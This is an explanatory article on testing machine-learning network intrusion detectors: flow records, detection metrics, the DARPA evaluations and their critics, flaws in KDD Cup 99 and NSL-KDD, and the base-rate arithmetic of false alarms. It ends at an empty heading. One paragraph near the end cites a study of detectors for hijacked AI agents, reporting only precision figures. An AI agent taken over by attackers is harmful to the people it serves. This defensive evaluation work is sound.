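# Testing machine-learning network intrusion detectors under realistic conditions: attack rates, benign traffic and test networks

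## How learned intrusion detectors work and how they are scored

A network intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many such systems compare traffic with hand-written rules. Since the 1990s researchers have also built learned detectors, which derive their decision rule from recorded traffic. A training program adjusts a statistical model until it separates the recorded attacks from ordinary traffic, or until it describes ordinary traffic well enough for attacks to stand out. Learned detectors often score close to 100% in published tests. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, contrasted those scores with the intrusions that organisations still take weeks or months to discover, and attributed the difference to flaws in the tests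 and their data. Even a carefully run test may have far more frequent attacks, more uniform ordinary traffic and different machines than the network where the detector will be used.

### From packets to flow records

Computers exchange data in packets. A packet begins with headers, which hold the addresses of the two machines, the port numbers that direct the data to a particular program on each, and some control flags. A payload, such as the text of a web page or part of a file, may follow the headers.

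The documentation for *conn.log*, the connection log of the open-source traffic monitor Zeek, gives one web request as an example. On 5 June 2020, a machine on a private network used curl, a command-line program, to fetch the front page of testmyids.com. After a brief exchange with a name server, the machine opened a connection to port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web traffic, with the standard three-packet handshake. It sent a 77-byte text request beginning with GET. The server answered with 295 bytes, and both sides closed the connection. The connection lasted 0.254 seconds, with six packets going out and four coming back.

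Zeek condensed these ten packets into one line. The line gives the start time, the two addresses and ports, the protocol, the duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, and a short code for the order of events. It does not contain the text of the request or the reply.

Such a line is a flow record. *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting these records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. Under that definition the web request makes two flows, one for each direction, but Zeek pairs them and writes one record. Monitoring devices also split long conversations into several records. The number of flows in a recording, and any error rate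 per flow, therefore depend partly on the software that produced the records.

Intrusion detectors rely on flow records even though these discard most of the data sent over the network. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, give three reasons: encryption hides payloads, privacy rules restrict reading them, and fast networks carry too much traffic to inspect packet by packet.

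### From flow records to an alarm

A model takes numbers as input, and the numbers that describe one unit of traffic are its features. For the web request, they might be the duration, the four packet and byte counts, and quantities derived from these, such as 3.8 bytes received per byte sent or 39 packets per second. Designers convert categories such as the protocol into columns of zeros and ones. They usually leave out the addresses, because a model could otherwise learn which machines launched the attacks in the recording and nothing about the attacks themselves.

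A password-guessing attack, unlike the web request, does not fit into one record. Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote machines, and attackers try long lists of usernames and passwords on SSH servers. Hellemons, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *SSHCure*, plot one such attack on the campus network of the University of Twente. For roughly 1,000 seconds, the attacker probed the university's addresses for machines that accept SSH connections, in flows that averaged 1.5 packets. For the next 750 seconds, the attacker tried passwords on a small subset of those machines, and the average rose to 11 packets. A flow of 11 to 14 packets probably holds three failed logins. Sporadic traffic then continued for about another 1,000 seconds. In attacks of this pattern, such traffic comes from commands that the attacker runs on a machine after guessing its password.

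SSH encrypts the passwords, so there is little to find in the payloads. A single flow is also weak evidence of an attack, since an employee who has forgotten a password produces the same one. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) class password guessing as a collective anomaly in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, because each event is unremarkable and only the accumulation is suspicious. Features for this attack therefore have to span many events. The features in *SSHafe* (2026), a learned SSH detector, cover a thirty-second sliding window, which held about 38 attempts during an attack and one or two in normal use.

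*Refined Detection of SSH Brute-Force Attackers Using Machine Learning* (Hynek, Beneš and colleagues, 2020) describes each step up to the alarm. The system starts from flow records that also list the length of every packet. From more than 70 candidate features, the researchers kept 11, including the sizes of the ninth to twelfth SSH packets in a flow. The login stage of the protocol begins at the ninth packet, and a server's replies to wrong passwords usually have the same size, so repeated failures produce a run of nearly equal packet sizes. A model labels each flow as a failed or successful login. The system stores these labels for at least 24 hours and raises an alarm once consecutive failures from one address pass a threshold, which the researchers set at three.

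### Signatures, anomalies and classifiers

A signature detector compares traffic with hand-written patterns. The *Rules Format* section of the manual for Suricata, a widely used open-source detector, divides a rule into an action (usually "alert"), a header that names the protocol, addresses, ports and direction, and options that specify what to look for. Its example rule raises an alert when a machine inside the network requests an outside web address that contains the word "rule".

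The site in the web request above exists to set off a signature. Its front page is the line "uid=0(root) gid=0(root) groups=0(root)", which a Unix machine prints when its administrator account runs the command "id". If a web server sends that line, an intruder may have gained control and be checking which account they hold. Branch (2018), in *Alerts not working for sites with GZIP encoding including 'testmyids.com'*, quotes the rule, which matches any packet that contains the first part of the line. In the mailing-list thread *Test IDS/IPS and NSM functionality of Suricata* (2019), one user reported two alerts from the request, although there was no attack. An alert that matches its rule correctly but has a legitimate explanation is a benign trigger. The rule can also miss the line. Branch expected no alert when an ordinary browser visits the same page, because the server compresses its reply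 to the browser and the rule applies to the raw bytes.

Designers train an anomaly detector on benign traffic alone, and it scores each new unit by how far that unit departs from the training traffic. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign records. A record that it reconstructs badly gets a high score. Such a detector can in principle flag an attack that nobody has recorded before. Rimmer and colleagues list three conditions for this to work: the training traffic must be free of attacks, attacks must differ enough from normal traffic, and whatever differs must be malicious. The last condition fails when someone installs a new backup program, because its traffic is unusual but harmless. Rimmer and colleagues also note that commercial products very rarely use anomaly detection on its own.

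A classifier learns from labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. A common choice is the random forest, which consists of many decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about feature values. Classifiers tend to do well on the kinds of attack included in their training data. They assign an unfamiliar attack to the class it most resembles, which may be benign. Labelling the examples also takes a lot of work. Hynek and colleagues obtained labels by diverting attackers from a production server to an isolated copy on which every login fails, so that they could label the traffic from the server's own log.

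"Learned detector" here covers anomaly detectors and classifiers. *SSHCure* works on flow records but isn't a learned detector, because its developers chose its thresholds themselves from measurements on their campus. It identifies password guessing when one source sends at least 20 flows a minute, each with 8 to 14 packets.

### Counting right and wrong answers

For any unit of traffic there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 10,000 flows, of which 1,000 belong to attacks:

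| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious units that raise an alarm: 900 / 1,000, or 90%.
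- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign units that raise an alarm: 90 / 9,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 900 / 990, or about 91%.
- Accuracy is the share of all units that the detector labels correctly: 9,810 / 10,000, or 98.1%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.90.

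Accuracy overstates a detector's performance when one class dominates. A program that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on these flows. F1 avoids this problem because it is calculated without true negatives. Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the base rate, which is the share of units that are truly malicious. On a network where attacks are rarer than the 10% here, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a lower precision.

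All of these figures also depend on the unit of analysis, which is what the evaluator counts. The model of Hynek and colleagues labelled single flows with 99.47% accuracy, which means about 185 mistakes in their 35,000 flows. When they instead counted attacking addresses, after applying the threshold of three failures, the same data yielded no false alarms, because isolated mistakes rarely add up to a run of failures. *SSHafe* similarly argues that missing one attempt does little harm because an attacker makes so many. That argument suits password guessing but would not apply to an attack that succeeds in a single flow.

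Most learned detectors give each unit a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for every threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve rises steeply at the left edge. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious unit scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC includes thresholds that no operator would use, such as one that raises an alarm on half of all benign traffic, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

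A precision-recall curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. If an evaluator lowers the base rate of attacks by adding more benign traffic of the same kind, the ROC curve doesn't change, because each of its axes is a share within one class, but the precision-recall curve drops. Campos prefers the area under the precision-recall curve when attacks are a small minority.

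### Where the test traffic comes from

To fill in the table of outcomes, an evaluator must know which units were malicious, which is easiest when the evaluator launched the attacks. A testbed is a controlled network on which researchers generate and record both benign and attack traffic. A benchmark dataset is a labelled recording, often from a testbed, published so that different groups can test on the same data. A deployment is the use of a detector on a working network with its own machines, users, attackers and security staff.

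In most studies, the evaluator splits one benchmark dataset at random, trains the model on 70% or 80% of the flows, and scores it on the rest. A stratified split keeps each class in the same proportion in the training and test sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into ten parts, trains the model ten times, holding out a different part for testing each time, and averages the results. All these procedures guard against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, unless the held-out flows are near-copies of the training flows, as they often are when one attack produces thousands of similar flows.

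A large dataset can still contain very few examples of some attacks. Campos's version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular benchmark, has 2,271,320 benign flows but only 21 flows of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form. A 70/30 split between training and testing leaves about six of the 21 for testing, so detecting or missing a single flow changes the detection rate for that attack by about 17 percentage points.

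A random split has a more basic limit, which extra data cannot remove. The training and test flows come from the same machines, weeks and attack tools, so the score describes how the model would do on more of the same traffic. Traffic on a working network usually has no correct labels to score against. Hynek and colleagues tried their detector on 86,000 flows from 564 clients, captured on the link between the Czech academic network and its European counterpart. They looked up the flagged addresses in AbuseIPDB, a public register of addresses with a record of abuse, and investigated the eight unlisted ones by hand. They found two of these highly suspicious but could not determine whether they were malicious, and counted both as false alarms. The check cannot give a detection rate because it covered only flagged addresses and so left out any attackers the detector missed.

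Hellemons and colleagues tested *SSHCure*, which detects password guessing over SSH, on two week-long recordings from Twente in which they had identified 130 attacks by hand. It raised no false alarms. Hynek and colleagues later ran a detector based on the same algorithm on the network they monitored, and it reported several innocent machines as attackers. These machines ran automated tools that log in over SSH every few seconds or minutes, carry out one command and disconnect. In a flow record, such logins look much like password guesses. When Hynek and colleagues added this kind of traffic to the training data for their own detector, it classified the traffic correctly. The Twente score could therefore be accurate for the recorded traffic and still be a poor guide to performance on a network with other machines.

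## The first shared test network and its critics, 1998 to 2009

Before 1998, a team with a new intrusion detector usually tested it alone, against a handful of attacks and little ordinary traffic. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was paying several groups to develop detectors and wanted to compare them, so it sponsored MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run a series of evaluations. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes the 1998 round. The laboratory modeled the evaluations on DARPA's yearly evaluations of speech recognition, which had given that field shared recordings and made it easier for newcomers to enter.

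### A simulated Air Force base

Lincoln Laboratory first considered recording a working network while launching attacks on it, but this would have exposed private data and could have damaged the network. It also considered removing the private data from a real recording and adding attacks afterwards. Someone would have had to check every email, file transfer and web page for confidential material, and adding the attacks might have left detectable traces. It decided instead to generate all the traffic, benign and malicious, on an isolated network.

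The testbed imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. The base's side had a gateway and three real Unix machines, which were the main targets of the attacks. The gateway ran a modified operating system that let one computer act as hundreds of PCs and workstations. Two more gateways on the internet side simulated hundreds of workstations and thousands of web servers. A recorder just outside the base's router captured the packets that passed in and out.

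Scripts simulated the users. A simulated programmer edited and compiled C programs, sent mail and read manual pages, while a simulated secretary edited documents and sent mail. Statistical profiles determined when each type of user logged in, for how long, and which commands they typed. Lincoln composed some of the emails by matching the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages. A program copied web pages into the testbed from thousands of sites popular with government and university staff. The mix of services, and its variation over the day, followed measurements from Air Force bases. People performed tasks too complex to script, such as upgrading software.

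Lincoln scripted the attacks too, and each took between a week and a month to develop. They fell into four categories. Probes scan a network for machines and weaknesses. Denial-of-service attacks disrupt a machine or service. In remote-to-local attacks, an outsider without an account on a machine gains access to it, and in user-to-root attacks, an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. One attack written for the evaluation, HTTP-tunnel, relied on software already installed on the victim machine. Once a day this software contacted what looked like a normal web server, and the attacker's commands came back disguised as web pages.

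Participants tuned their systems on training data with labelled attacks, then ran them on unlabelled test data that included some new kinds of attack. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second round, which changed the design in several ways.

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | 6 | 8 |
| Attack types | 38 | 58 |
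| Attacks launched | more than 300 | more than 200 |
| Training data | 7 weeks, including attacks | 3 weeks, with attacks in only one |
| Test data | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Main targets | 3 Unix machines | 3 Unix machines and 1 Windows NT machine |
| Packet recording | outside the base | outside and inside the base |

The two attack-free weeks in 1999 were for training anomaly detectors. The second round also added attacks from inside the base and stealthy versions of the 1998 attacks.

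### Scores and findings

In 1998 participants scored every connection in the test data by how likely it was to be part of an attack. Lincoln used these scores to draw ROC curves, but plotted false alarms per day instead of the false-alarm rate. The test data held roughly 66,000 normal sessions a day, so the reference level of 10 false alarms a day was equal to about 0.015% of normal sessions.

The best systems in 1998 detected nearly all of the 17 probes but only 65% of the 43 denial-of-service attacks. They detected 60% to 70% of the 38 user-to-root attacks and fewer than 35% of the 22 remote-to-local ones. These percentages are rough because each category had so few attacks. Lippmann and colleagues put two standard deviations at 12 to 18 percentage points. The best system overall used handwritten rules and detected about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. It had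 the advantage of reading activity logs from one of the target machines as well as network traffic. A system that learned its rules from network data alone detected 64%, with 20 false alarms a day. That was close to what the handwritten rules achieved without the logs.

Old attacks, meaning those included in the training data, were much easier to detect than new ones. At 10 false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks, but less than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. The 1999 round concentrated on this weakness, and the gap appeared again. The best systems detected 72% of old attacks in their original form and 19% of new ones, and no system detected any instance of ten attack types.

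By 2000 more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data, which gave the field its first shared benchmark. The evaluations also persuaded DARPA to put more emphasis on detecting new attacks. The case for that emphasis has held up well because it hardly depends on whether the benign traffic from simulated office work was realistic. The false-alarm figures have held up less well because they do depend on that traffic.

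### McHugh's critique

McHugh, at Carnegie Mellon University, published the most detailed criticism in 2000, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He worked almost entirely from the published record, on the principle that the designers of an experiment this size should publish enough for other researchers to replicate it.

A false-alarm rate measured on artificial traffic is informative only if real traffic would set off the same detectors about as often. McHugh found no sign that Lincoln had checked this. The laboratory described its traffic as similar to that of Air Force bases, but it mostly documented similarities in the wording of emails and the frequency of Unix commands, neither of which indicates how many false alarms a detector will raise. Real networks also carry much harmless "crud", such as storms of connection resets, packet fragments that carry a "don't fragment" flag, and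 retransmissions that differ from the original. A detector could reasonably flag such packets, and as far as McHugh could tell, nobody had considered including them. The background traffic also appeared to lack the innocent scans that working networks receive constantly, so designers could make their systems very sensitive to scans in the evaluation without causing more false alarms.

McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results. He argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it did not affect the outcome, for instance with a pilot study, and Lincoln had published no such study. Lippmann and colleagues conceded part of this in Lincoln's report on the 1999 round, where they warned readers not to misinterpret the low false-alarm rates, which may have come from the light traffic and its nearly constant mix of services. They planned to check the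 rates on live traffic with a few of the best systems. Lincoln later automated much of the testbed's operation in a successor called LARIAT.

McHugh calculated average traffic rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second for four days of the 1998 training data. The simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations, yet one building at Portland State University with about 100 averaged around 500 kilobits per second. Lincoln's figure for 1999, 411 megabytes a day, works out at about 40 kilobits per second over the testbed's 22-hour day. Lippmann and colleagues replied that the volume was low for a large commercial or academic site but matched what they had measured on a small base when the project began. The low volume also kept the files small enough to send over the internet. They were defending the testbed's realism for one small base, and their reply does not establish how the detectors would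 behave on a busier network.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local, 99 denial-of-service and 64 probes, whereas on real networks probes were by far the most common. A detection rate averaged over all attacks therefore reflected Lincoln's choice of mix. McHugh reported that Lincoln played down the average, but that DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. The attacks were also concentrated on a few machines. Apart from scans, they touched only the three Unix targets, another Linux machine that could take on various addresses, and the router. A participant who noticed this in the training data could have configured a detector to ignore every other machine, which would have cut false alarms without improving the detector, though McHugh accused nobody of doing this.

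### False alarms per what?

DARPA had set its researchers a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and McHugh asked what total that percentage referred to. Some detectors make a decision on each packet, while others may follow a whole connection before deciding. McHugh argued that the right denominator for each system is the number of decisions it makes on benign data. The 1998 scoring used the number of connections for every system, which suited some designs better than others. It also gave no credit to a system that recognised a long attack at its last connection and then went back to label the earlier ones.

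The target false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing what unit the detector judges. At 66,000 normal sessions a day, it would mean 66 false alarms. If the detector judged packets instead, the same rate would produce far more, because there are many more packets than sessions. Axelsson had already argued in 1999 that, at a rate of 0.1%, false alarms could still far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare.

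Lincoln's published curves used false alarms per day, which avoided the need for the denominator of a false-alarm rate. Lincoln had carried this measure over from word-spotting, the automatic search for chosen words in recorded speech. McHugh traced it to a company called Verbex in the late 1970s. One of Verbex's founders, Stephen Moshier, recalled that a military customer had thought an operator could cope with only so many alarms in a given time. The measure was therefore based on the operator's capacity rather than on any property of the signal. Network traffic does not arrive at a fairly steady pace as speech does. Changing the timestamps in the recording would change the number of false alarms per day even if every decision stayed the same. McHugh estimated that the evaluated systems might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on a network carrying megabits per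 second.

The 1999 round made this problem worse. Lincoln stopped labelling connections because participants had found it hard to match their alerts to them and some inside attacks produced no network traffic. An alert now needed only a time, a target address and a score, and it counted as a detection if it fell within the period of an attack on that target, usually with 60 seconds' leeway. This was simpler for participants, but without a count of benign decisions, nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate.

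McHugh's last main objection concerned the ROC curve, which requires graded scores. Most of the 1998 systems answered only yes or no, which produces a single point. Lincoln asked participants to supply graded scores in 1999. At a planning meeting, someone suggested that a system that recognises an attack as a sequence of four steps could report 25% confidence after the first step, 50% after the second, and so on. McHugh objected that completing half of a pattern doesn't make an attack 50% likely. The likelihood depends on how often benign traffic completes the same steps, which nobody had measured even for the simulated traffic.

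Some of the criticism improved the second evaluation. At the suggestion of McHugh and others, participants examined why their systems had missed attacks and raised false alarms. Many of the misses had simple causes that looked fixable, such as a protocol that the system did not monitor. The false alarms were more worrying, because participants attributed them to normal variation and to benign traffic that resembled attacks. McHugh thought the crucial flaw was that no one had validated the background traffic, and that the false-alarm results deserved little weight until someone did.

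### Artefacts in the simulated traffic

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, made the comparison that McHugh had found missing, between the attack-free 1999 traffic and traffic they had recorded on a university department's server. They were looking for simulation artefacts, which are regularities caused by the way a testbed produces its traffic. A detector can exploit these regularities instead of signs of attack.

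They found many. In the simulation, a field in the packet headers often took a few values that all appeared early on. In the real traffic the same field took many values, and new ones kept turning up:

- Clients outside the simulated base used only 29 source addresses to open connections. The real server saw 24,924, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording.
- The time-to-live field, a counter that each router on a packet's path reduces by one, took 9 of its 256 possible values in the simulation and 177 in the real traffic.
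- Every simulated packet that opened an incoming connection carried exactly four bytes of TCP options, which are optional settings for the connection. In the real traffic the number ranged from 0 to 28.
- No simulated packet had a checksum error, the sign of data corrupted in transit. A small fraction of real packets did.

The contents of the simulated traffic were just as uniform. Its web requests named five versions of browser software, while real requests named 807 and sometimes contained misspelled or malformed commands.

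The simulation can make an anomaly detector seem far more precise than it is. Suppose a detector records every time-to-live value in the training traffic and raises an alarm at any value it has not seen. On the real server, new values would keep appearing in harmless packets and cause false alarms, but they hardly ever appear in the simulated traffic.

Time-to-live values also distinguished attacks from background traffic in the 1999 data. Most background packets had values of 127 or 254, while 126 and 253 occurred only in attacks. An extra router on the path would cause this difference of one, which has nothing to do with what an attack does. It may have arisen because, by Lincoln's own account, Lippmann and colleagues ran the attacks from a separate, dedicated machine to make them easier to verify. A detector that learned the usual values could then catch attacks by identifying the machine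 that sent them, which would not work on a real attacker's packets.

Mahoney and Chan wrote a deliberately crude detector that looked at a single byte in the packets that open connections and raised an alarm when that byte took a new value. With a well-chosen byte, such as one from the source address, its score on the simulated data was competitive with those of serious systems in the original evaluation. The detector would be impractical on a real network, where every new visitor to a website could set it off.

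Mahoney and Chan mixed the real traffic into the simulated traffic, in both the training and the test data. The detector then learns that the time-to-live field takes many values, so 126 no longer stands out. With this method, nobody needs to list the artefacts beforehand. When they tried it on several anomaly detectors, including their own, the number of detections fell. They also examined the cause of each remaining alarm and found that a larger share were now connected with the attack. Some of the lost detections had been correct only by accident.

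Mixing works only if the detector treats the two sources as one body of traffic. Many detectors build a separate model for each server or service. Such a detector would learn the real server's traffic in one model and the simulated servers' traffic in another, and the artefacts would remain in the second. Mahoney and Chan therefore had to study each detector, and sometimes modify it or the real traffic, to make it model both sources together. Their server also received traffic for only some of the services in the simulation, so mixing could not correct the models of the others.

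The real traffic may also contain unlabelled attacks, and its owners generally can't publish it for privacy reasons, which is why Lincoln built a simulation. Another group that repeats the procedure with its own traffic may get different scores. The attacks still come from the testbed. The study also provides little evidence about signature detectors, whose rules don't depend on what normal traffic looks like, although the clean background could still reduce their false alarms.

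### KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

Most machine-learning researchers encountered the DARPA data as a table prepared for the 1999 KDD Cup, a yearly contest attached to a data-mining conference. The task was to classify connections from the 1998 evaluation, and it drew 24 entries. Instead of packets, the table contained about 4.9 million training records, each with a label and 41 features, including the duration, the bytes sent each way, the number of failed logins and the number of recent connections to the same machine. With this table, anyone could train an intrusion detector without knowing how to read network traffic.

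The table omits the time-to-live field and the source addresses, so a model trained on it cannot use those artefacts. It still includes traffic from the scripted users, whose behaviour varies much less than that of real people. It also overrepresents attacks that send many packets. In a smurf attack, for example, the attacker tricks many machines into sending replies to one victim. On one day of the 1998 training data, the testbed recorded 527,848 such reply packets, nearly all from a single attack that lasted about 15 minutes, against 4,341 web connections. Lippmann and colleagues had counted an attack like this once, however many packets it contained. In the KDD table each packet became a separate record, and about 80% of all records were attacks.

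Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were exact duplicates of others. A model trained on these records learns mostly to recognise the floods, and its test score depends mostly on them too. They also trained 21 classifiers on samples of the data, and all 21 correctly labelled the same 86% of the test records. Even a weak method therefore scores well on this test, and good methods score almost the same.

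Their replacement, NSL-KDD, keeps one copy of each record. They also sampled the remaining records to increase the share that many of the 21 classifiers had got wrong. The result has about 126,000 training records and 22,500 test records, small enough for researchers to use whole instead of picking their own subsets. Scores on it are lower and more spread out, which makes it better for ranking classifiers.

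Removing duplicates could not make the underlying traffic more realistic, and Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that the problems McHugh had described remained. The benign records still come from scripts that imitated one small base in 1998, and the attacks are equally old. Records that differ in a single count also remain, so one flood can still supply many near-copies. Evaluators cannot group these by attack campaign because the table gives no times or addresses. Roughly half of the records in NSL-KDD are attacks, but because records were selected by difficulty, this share does not match the attack rate of any network, real or simulated. Precision measured on NSL-KDD therefore does not apply to a deployed detector.

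Researchers nevertheless kept using both sets. Papers published in 2025 still reported the accuracy of new learned detectors on NSL-KDD, and some used the original KDD Cup records, more than 25 years after Lincoln's scripts generated the traffic.

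## The arithmetic of rare attacks, from 1999 onward

Lincoln Laboratory's evaluations measured how many attacks each detector caught and how often it raised false alarms. An operator looking at an alarm also needs to know how likely it is to be true. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated that chance for a small hypothetical site. If a detector there caught every attack but wrongly flagged one benign record in a thousand, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

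### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector judges N units of traffic in a day, and a share π of them, the base rate, is malicious. Write TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-alarm rate. The πN malicious units produce TPR·πN true alarms, and the (1 − π)N benign units produce FPR·(1 − π)N false ones. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels:

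precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. Axelsson called the result the Bayesian detection rate. A ratio is often easier to work with:

true alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

The first factor on the right describes the detector and the second describes the network. TPR cannot exceed 1, so once a detector catches most attacks, only a lower false-alarm rate can improve the ratio much. When attacks are rare, true alarms outnumber false ones only if FPR is below roughly TPR × π.

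Axelsson introduced the effect with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

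### Two intrusions a day

Axelsson's hypothetical site had a few tens of Unix workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines produced 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. There were two intrusions a day, and each left traces in ten records, so π, the fraction of records that showed traces of an intrusion, was 20 / 1,000,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

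With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, the site gets 20 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, a precision of about 66%. If the detection rate drops to 70%, precision only falls to 58%. If detection stays perfect but the false-alarm rate rises to 10⁻³, the site gets 1,000 false alarms for the same 20 true ones, and precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

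The absence of an alarm tells the operator almost nothing new, because 99.998% of the records at this site are benign anyway.

In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson set a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ and compared it with published results. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, which meant that only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. The best system in the 1998 DARPA evaluation came close to the target, as did two methods that had learned normal sequences of operating-system calls. Axelsson doubted that the DARPA result would hold elsewhere. Lincoln Laboratory had varied the attacks between the training and test data but apparently not the background traffic, which would favour a detector with a narrow model of normal use.

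The target false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ depends on assumed numbers, because Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions occur and called the probabilities subjective. At that false-alarm rate, precision would be about 6% if the site had two intrusions a month instead of two a day, and over 99% if it had 200 a day. The general argument still holds at these other rates, but the 10⁻⁵ target does not, and it can't be carried over from audit records on a few dozen machines to flows on a large network.

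Axelsson also assumed that a single security officer, who probably has other duties, judges the alarms one by one and loses faith in the detector when about half of them are false. No one had tested this threshold on security staff. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that people would lose faith even sooner. In the model, all intrusions are equally hard to detect and equally important.

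### Records, events and the number of alarms

Axelsson sometimes counted "events" of ten records each instead of single records. An intrusion then fills one event, and the day's totals change as follows:

| Unit judged | Units a day | Malicious units | False alarms at FPR 10⁻⁵ | False alarms at FPR 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit record | 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten-record event | 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

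The base rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both rows, because grouping divides the malicious and the total units by the same number. Precision is therefore also the same, but at the lower false-alarm rate grouping reduces the officer's load from thirty alarms a day to three. Axelsson assumed that the site could cope with at most 100 false alarms a day. A detector that judges events meets this limit at a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³, but only 2% of its alarms are then correct.

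The table assumes that the detector has the same false-alarm rate on events as on records, which testing it on records doesn't establish. Suppose it classifies each record separately, with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, and flags an event whenever it flags any record inside. Its ten false alarms a day will probably fall in ten different events, while the twenty true alarms fall in two. Precision per event is then 2 / 12, or 17%, compared with 66% per record, for the same decisions. If the false alarms come in a single burst from one faulty program, they may fill only one event, and precision per event rises to about 66%.

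An error rate per flow or per packet does not show how errors cluster, although clustering largely determines the operator's workload. Axelsson acknowledged that fixing the unit at ten records avoided the problem of choosing one, and proposed different units for different detectors and types of intrusion. Botnet researchers often judge whole machines, which also changes the base rate.

### A benchmark score on a quieter network

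Near-perfect scores can hide the same problem. In CIC-IDS2017, the benchmark that Campos used, about 20% of flows belong to attacks. On a test set of 100,000 flows with that share of attacks, a detector with a precision and recall of 0.997 would catch 19,940 of the 20,000 malicious flows. Since precision equals recall, it would raise 20,000 alarms, of which 60 would be false. With 80,000 benign flows, the false-alarm rate would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

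If both error rates stayed the same on a network with Axelsson's base rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the detector would raise 20 true alarms and 750 false ones per million flows. Precision would fall from 99.7% to 2.6%.

There is little reason to expect both rates to carry over to a working network. The calculation changes the number of benign flows but assumes they are of the same kind. A working network has services, faults and user habits that the benchmark lacks, and its attackers may use other methods. The 60 errors may also have come from one or two odd services that the new network either doesn't have or uses constantly. An operator would probably also raise the detector's threshold, which would reduce both false alarms and detections. The 2.6% figure is therefore not a forecast, but it does show that a detector with 99.7% precision on a benchmark can have very poor precision in use, even on the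 generous assumption that it works just as well there.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, shows how much precision can depend on the kind of benign case. It tests programs that judge whether an attacker has taken over an AI agent. With attacks fixed at 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the benign cases were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard to tell from attacks, and 3.9% when all of them were.

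When precision drops between two tests, an evaluator can separate the effect of the base rate from a real loss of performance. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of detectors that trace how programs and files on a computer affect one another, divides precision by the base rate to get a quantity called lift. Random alarms would have a lift of 1. For a detector called MAGIC, precision fell 1,600-fold between two test targets. The base rate accounted for a factor of 280, and lift fell by the remaining factor of 5.7, from 26 to 4.6. However, lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 5 on a benchmark with 20% attacks, so comparing lift across very different base rates can also mislead.

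### Which curves move with the base rate

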